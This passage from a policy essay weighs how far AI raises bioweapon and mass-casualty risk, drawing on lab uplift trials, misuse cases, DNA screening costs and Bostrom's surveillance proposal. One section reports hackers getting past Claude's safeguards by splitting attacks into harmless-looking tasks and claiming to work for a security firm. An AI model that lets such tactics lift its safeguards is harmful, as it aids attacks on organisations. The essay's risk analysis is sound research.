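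A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, a step they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely and that measuring a small one would take a bigger sample.

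These results suggest that the AI of mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's laboratory test. The test requires a success rate 10 percentage points better, and a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. If we apply the 1.32 estimate to everyone without a PhD in his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 0.16% to 0.18%. Even the top of its interval, 2.35, gives 0.22%.

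But 6.6% of beginners succeeded without AI, whereas Righetti had assumed that only 1% of science graduates could make a virus. The comparison is loose, because his 1% refers to a harder virus and the beginners had a fully equipped laboratory. Still, the difference is a reason to check whether the rate without AI is too low.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer models may help beginners more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Bad advice is easier to fix than the cause many people had assumed, a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. The paper also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. The trial may therefore understate what current AI can do, but only another trial could show by how much.

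Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says setting up the first trial took four people more than a year. Companies release new models much faster than that, so a trial is likely to be out of date when its results appear.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real drug and genetics research and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They did much better when given a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't apply it where it was relevant. A beginner would be unlikely to supply the right hint, but an expert might.

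AI may also help experts more than beginners. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model describes a test in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the judges considered no plan fully workable. Written plans are much easier to produce than viruses, and there seems to be no laboratory trial with experts. This gap matters because PhDs account for most of the risk in Righetti's model without the new AI. Doubling only their success rate would raise the yearly chance from 0.16% to 0.28%, a larger increase than the most favourable estimate from the trial with beginners would produce.

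Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* multiplies the chances of success at each step, as Sandberg and Nelson do. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is below 1%. If AI makes one step certain, the overall chance only doubles. But smaller improvements at every step raise it more. Raising each step from 50% to 60% makes overall success 3.6 times as likely, and raising each to 70% makes it more than ten times as likely.

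Automation could remove some of the manual steps. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Few people have access to such a laboratory, and its owner can check customers' requests.

### Deliberate misuse so far

Most known cases of people using AI to do harm involve hacking, and a few involve bombings. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each attack. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks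 that looked harmless and claiming to work for a security company. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

AI has also played a small part in physical attacks. Police said that the man who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also asked an AI chatbot about explosives. Several people were hurt, but only the attackers died. People built similar bombs long before chatbots existed, so neither case shows that AI enabled an attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

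These cases can't be used to estimate a rate of mass killing. They show that determined users can get past safeguards, and that in hacking, AI has helped individuals and also helped capable groups do more. Companies detect only some misuse and choose what to publish, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

### States and organised groups

Hersman and Nelson object to the focus on pandemic viruses as well as the focus on lone attackers. In the passage that Mauroni quotes, they argue that chemical weapons, explosives and germs that don't spread between people each require different technical steps. A company could therefore make its AI safe against one kind of attack and miss the others. They want separate tests for each kind.

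Righetti focuses on lone novices because they gain the most from AI. He cites an assessment that puts the chance of making a pandemic virus today at 5% at most for novices, 40% to 50% for somewhat capable groups, and 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. The novices' larger gain is a good reason to study them when measuring what AI adds, but not to leave groups and states out of an estimate of the total risk, since they may be more dangerous even if AI hardly helps them.

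The historical record supports Hersman and Nelson on states. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list 18 cases of states using or possibly using biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. They halve that rate for the future, to a 10% chance per year, because most cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention and many occurred during great-power wars. They put the chance of a state attack that kills thousands or tens of thousands at 1% per year. That is several times Righetti's rate for lone attackers without the new AI, though an epidemic could kill far more people.

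States already have scientists and money, so better instructions would probably change their behaviour less than a war or the collapse of the convention would. AI could still make a secret programme harder to expose, because a programme with far fewer people than the Soviet one would have fewer potential defectors like Pasechnik.

Mauroni doubts that AI changes much for either states or loners. He argues that states could manage with the biological weapons they already know, and that an angry loner would find it far easier to buy a rifle. He also challenges people who worry about this to name a terrorist group that is able to use AI for such a weapon and wants to. He is probably right that most violent people would choose a gun, but Righetti's model already assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million attempts an attack each year, so his argument lowers the estimate only if the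 true number is even smaller.

### AI in defence

AI can also lower the risk at several points in Righetti's model. Better checks on customers could stop more attackers, faster detection could keep an outbreak from becoming an epidemic, and faster vaccine development could reduce the deaths. Halving both the share of attackers who get through and the chance that an attack spreads would cut his estimate from 1.05% to about 0.26%.

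Some of this work has begun. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). It will use AI to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a start-up that says its AI can recognise engineered pathogens, research on tracing the source of an attack, and new American rules on orders of synthetic DNA. None of these measures has been tested in a real attack.

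The specialists in the 2025 survey put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at only 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen orders and AI companies protected their models against misuse. The lower forecast assumed that the most advanced models would stay on the companies' own computers. Several companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have instead released models that anyone can download and modify, and a company can't restore the safeguards on a copy that someone else controls. The danger from these copies depends on how long they lag behind the best models and on whether screening and vaccines improve in that time.

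## What the failure rates imply for preparing against misuse

Once a company releases a downloadable AI model, or a laboratory publishes a dangerous method, nobody can reliably withdraw it. Safeguards against misuse then have to work for as long as the danger lasts, which could be five years or several centuries. How reliable they must be depends mainly on how long that is and how much damage a single failure would do.

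### How reliable control must be

If breakdowns follow a Poisson process, a 90% chance of none in 100 years requires a rate of at most about 0.105% a year (since e^(−0.105) is about 0.90), or one breakdown in about 950 years. Control that breaks down once in 50 years fails about 19 times too often to meet that standard.

The table applies the same test to rates from the historical record.

| Kind of breakdown | Rate per year | Chance of none in 100 years | How many times too frequent |
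|---|---|---|---|
| War that kills 1% of humanity within a decade | 0.38% | 68% | 4 |
| Genocide or politicide in an average country | 0.6% | 53% | 6 |
| World war | 1.6% | 20% | 15 |
| Attack by a small group that kills at least 1,000 people | 1.8% | 17% | 17 |
| Secret breach of a main weapons treaty | 20% | Almost 0 | 190 |

None of these rates is low enough to meet the target. Two of the 95% intervals, for small-group attacks and for wars that kill 1% of humanity, extend down to about 0.05%, so bad luck may have made the record look worse than the underlying risk. But nobody could show from experience alone that a system met the target, because by the rule of three, 95% confidence would require about 2,850 years without a breakdown.

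A technology that would devastate civilisation the first time control lapsed therefore needs better control than history has shown. The requirement is much looser if people can contain most misuse. If 19 out of 20 breakdowns end with limited damage, one breakdown every 50 years leads to one catastrophe every 1,000 years, which meets the target.

Control can also be less reliable if the danger is temporary. Control that breaks down once in 50 years on average has a 90% chance of lasting five years, which may be long enough to develop a vaccine or another defence. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report for the American think tank IFP, defends controls on synthetic DNA as a way to gain time while defences against engineered pandemics are still years away.

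### Layered safeguards and common causes

Planners can use several ordinary safeguards instead of trying to build one that is nearly perfect. If two safeguards are each out of action in 5% of years and fail independently, both are down in 0.25% of years (0.05 × 0.05), or one year in 400. A breakdown happens only if someone attacks in such a year.

Adding a 1% yearly chance of an event that disables both safeguards raises the share of years with no working safeguard to about 1.25%, or one year in 80. The next table shows how much different improvements would help.

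| Arrangement | Years with no working safeguard |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards and a 1% common cause | 1.25% |
| The same, with each safeguard down half as often | 1.06% |
| The same, with a third safeguard that the common cause also disables | 1.01% |
| The same, with the common cause half as likely | 0.75% |
| The same, with a third safeguard that the common cause leaves working | 0.06% |

Improving the two existing safeguards barely reduces the risk. Adding a third of ordinary quality cuts it twentyfold, but only if the third keeps working when the other two fail.

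War and the capture of a government are the most important causes of several safeguards failing at once. A major war could give states a reason to use banned weapons, draw police and doctors away from their normal work, and cut off trade in medicines. A mass killer who takes over a government controls its police, courts and laboratories, as Hitler did within months of taking office.

An ordinary change of policy can also remove a safeguard in many places at once. In 2024 the US government required researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. An executive order cancelled the rules in May 2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and IFP reports that the government had not released a replacement by June 2026. The rules had also led at least one German supplier to adopt a better screening tool,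 because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### Restricting access

The main responses protect against different attackers and fail for different reasons:

| Response | Most useful against | Most likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | People who have to buy what they need | A state makes its own supplies, or a government drops the rules |
| Detection and policing | Plots that take a long time or involve many people | Attackers act alone and fast, or control the police |
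| Deterrence | Governments that want to survive | Attackers expect to stay hidden or are willing to die |
| Limiting the damage | Any attacker | Harm spreads faster than supplies, or war interrupts them |

DNA screening, in which suppliers check what customers order and who they are, has the best evidence on costs. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years. Voluntary guidance would bring net benefits of €193 million a year, a condition on EU research grants about €1.1 billion, and a legal requirement for everyone about €4.6 billion. The legal requirement would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 spent, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year. For Britain, IFP cites a lower estimate of £3.50 per £1.

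These benefits depend on assumptions about attacks and accidents that have rarely or never happened. If the true risk were less than a sixth of what RAND Europe assumes, the legal requirement would cost more than it saved. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, commissioned the study, and its employees wrote the IFP report, although RAND says its funders do not influence its findings. The cost estimate may be too high, though. It uses €100 for checking each flagged order, while some companies report about $20.

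The benefits rise so steeply because patchy screening is easy to get around. Suppose screening stops 90% of dangerous orders and attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. After each refusal, half of the attackers give up or are arrested, and the rest try again. If a share c of suppliers screen, the chance that one order succeeds is p = 1 − 0.9c, and the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds is p / (1 − (1 − p)/2).

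| Suppliers that screen | Attackers who eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| All | 18% |

The first 20% of suppliers to screen reduce successes by only 10 percentage points, but the last 20% reduce them by 26. In a more detailed model in IFP's report, patchy screening similarly has almost no benefit, and the benefit grows rapidly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers take part. IFP's target is 80%, partly because its model also includes people who don't order at all because they fear arrest.

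In support, IFP points to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of screening, because a car thief who steals every week will soon take a car with a transmitter, while an attacker may need only a few successful orders. Bostrom argues that deterrence can't stop people who would destroy civilisation even if they were certain to be caught.

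Restricting access works only while something essential is hard to get, so it would be little use in the easy nukes scenario.

The best available estimate, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is that DNA screening and safeguards on AI models would together cut the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4% a year. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the starting risk of 0.3%. The remaining 0.4% is still about four times the target rate and would give a 33% chance of at least one such epidemic in a century. But humanity would survive one, so control over this danger doesn't have to meet the target.

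These forecasts are uncertain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people for the probability of a similar outbreak in 2028, including an accidental one. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After the trial with laboratory beginners found no clear benefit from AI, the median among the 65 who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If one trial can lower the estimate by a third, planners shouldn't rely on small differences between such forecasts.

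### Policing, deterrence and limiting the damage

Policing can work even when officers are looking for something else, as it did each time Aum shelved its weapons work for fear of a raid. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many attacks an extra million dollars of policing prevents, but some measures are clearly cheap, such as the background checks Bostrom suggests for people who work in certain laboratories. These checks are most useful in the first few years after a discovery, when only specialists can use it. Better checks might have kept Bruce Ivins away from anthrax. Bostrom also recommends better protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors exposed only three of the 12 known secret weapons breaches, so it is worth encouraging insiders to report them.

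Deterrence is expensive, and its effect is disputed. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of most nuclear weapons during the Cold War could have saved more than $10 trillion. The weapons may have been worth the money if they prevented a third world war, but if Mueller is right that they made little difference, they mostly added danger. Deterrence is also the only one of the four responses that can itself cause the catastrophe, because it requires states to keep the means of mass killing ready for use.

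Limiting the damage helps no matter who the attacker is. It also helps against natural epidemics and accidents, so it can pay for itself even if nobody ever attacks. UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, used 117 papers to estimate that its work brings £7.20 of benefit for every £1 spent (range £5 to £21). The agency was assessing its own value, and the estimate covers all its work, not just defence against attacks.

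The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion, a new vaccine factory, and tests that look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater. These tests could give weeks of extra warning, but vaccines take much longer to reach everyone. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had the fastest vaccine rollout in history. Masks and other protective equipment can help from the first day, but only if someone has already stored enough.

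Food reserves matter most after a large nuclear war, when soot in the atmosphere could cool the climate and ruin harvests for several years. The world normally holds grain equal to roughly four months of consumption, which could cover a bad harvest in one region but not several failed harvests worldwide. Planners would also need ways to grow food in the cold and to move it between countries that may have just been at war.

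### Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

All these measures might be too weak against a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to contain. Bostrom argues that general protection would require far more effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. For today's population, $140 per person comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. Righetti values the extra harm from AI-assisted lone attackers at about $100 billion a year, so preventing all of it would be worth less than a tenth of the system's cost. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime,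 but this assumes that it works as intended.

Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning 100 innocent people for each plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

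National policing would not be enough if a single attack could kill billions, because one state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore wants a global authority that could compel such a state to do so. He also thinks the surveillance system may have to exist before the danger appears, since a published discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system and keep it mostly switched off.

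### The danger that a mass killer inherits the system

Bostrom acknowledges the most serious objection, that a world government could be a "single point of failure" and a surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". History gives a rough idea of the risk. In roughly 14,000 country-years since 1900, five governments have clearly killed about a million or more of the people under their rule. A world government as likely to do this as an average state would have about a 4% chance of doing so per century. The same calculation for genocide and politicide gives 47%.

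Suppose the system reduced the yearly chance of a devastating attack from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one in a century would fall from 63% to 10%, or by about 54 percentage points, which is more than either estimate of the risk of capture. But if the yearly chance was only 0.1% to begin with, reducing it to 0.01% would lower the chance over a century by less than 9 points, and the risk of capture could easily be greater. The case for the system therefore depends on how likely a devastating attack is without it, and no such attack has ever happened.

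Capture could also be worse than in any past case. Foreign armies defeated Hitler and the Khmer Rouge, and a rebel army ended the genocide in Rwanda. A world government that watched everyone would face no foreign army and could arrest rebels before they organised. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

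His main reply is that good design could reduce the risk. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only the information they needed. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. Both replies have some merit, but a takeover could defeat the first if the new rulers controlled all the independent bodies, as happened in Germany with the courts, the police and parliament.

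In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin sees the same conflict between stopping rogue attackers and keeping surveillance to its original purpose. In one of his scenarios, a temporary surveillance state becomes permanent. He rates stable global totalitarianism as less plausible than a catastrophic war, though he calls his ratings intuitive.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology, which protect against fewer threats but would give a tyrant much less power.

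### Would world governance end the danger?

Some researchers think the risk of concentrating power is worth taking because it could make humanity safe for good. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that global institutions able to settle disputes would make great-power wars and arms races less likely and improve cooperation against pandemics. The risk of human extinction would then be high for a few centuries and very low afterwards. Without such a change, even a moderate risk adds up. If Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century applied to every century, the chance over 1,000 years would be 84%.

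They draw on theories of international relations that predict such a system. Some realists, who think states care most about their own security, expect nuclear weapons to make independence too dangerous. Liberals expect trade, democracy and shared institutions to bind countries together. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states also want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state could guarantee this. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form.

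That would be very late, because if world wars continued at 1.6% a year, the chance of having none in 200 years would be only 4%. Jebari and Adler see some grounds for optimism in the growth of trade, from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But close trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914, and the recent loss of nuclear treaties shows that institutions can disappear. The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that states will ever give up their independence peacefully, because they see international institutions as tools of the most powerful countries.

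Jebari and Adler answer four objections, but not the objection that a mass killer might take over the system. This is a serious gap, because their argument depends on the system lasting for a very long time. If nobody can overthrow it, it keeps people safe while its rulers are good, but they have no way out if bad rulers take over.

The theorist Daniel Deudney offers a partial solution. He proposes that several separate authorities share control over the most destructive weapons, instead of a world state with its own arsenal, so that nobody can use them without the others' agreement. This makes capture harder, but it also slows action and can block it. If three authorities must agree and each independently and wrongly refuses 5% of the time, they fail to act in about 14% of cases. The UN Security Council veto already causes this problem.

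### What each view would fund first

People who share Pinker's view would first support the institutions they think reduced violence, especially police and courts in weak states, where mass killings are most common. Mueller would be more sceptical of spending to guard against unlikely attacks. He could reject compulsory DNA screening in Europe without contradicting himself if he thought RAND Europe had overestimated the risk more than sixfold.

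People who expect large failures to continue at a steady rate have less reason to trust any new method of prevention, since two centuries of new institutions have produced no clear fall in the rate of the largest wars. They would start by storing food, medicines and protective equipment in many countries, so that one war could not destroy or cut off all the supplies. Braumoeller might put crisis talks first, because he thinks world wars are ordinary wars that leaders failed to stop.

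If new technology is the main danger, the best thing to fund first is whatever keeps the hardest step hard. At present that probably means DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. Bostrom would combine this with what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would support better outbreak monitoring and discourage research into easier ways to enrich uranium. The order matters even if every invention is inevitable, because a vaccine that arrives before the weapon can save far more lives than one that arrives after.

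Sceptics about historical rates would prefer measures that are worth having whether the risk is high or low, such as public health work that saves lives every year. They could also pay to test safeguards directly. IFP recommends independent organisations that check whether DNA suppliers stop dangerous orders. If suppliers stopped all of 300 realistic test orders, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on their failure rate for such orders. An auditor could run 300 tests in a year, which would provide far more observations than the historical record of world wars.
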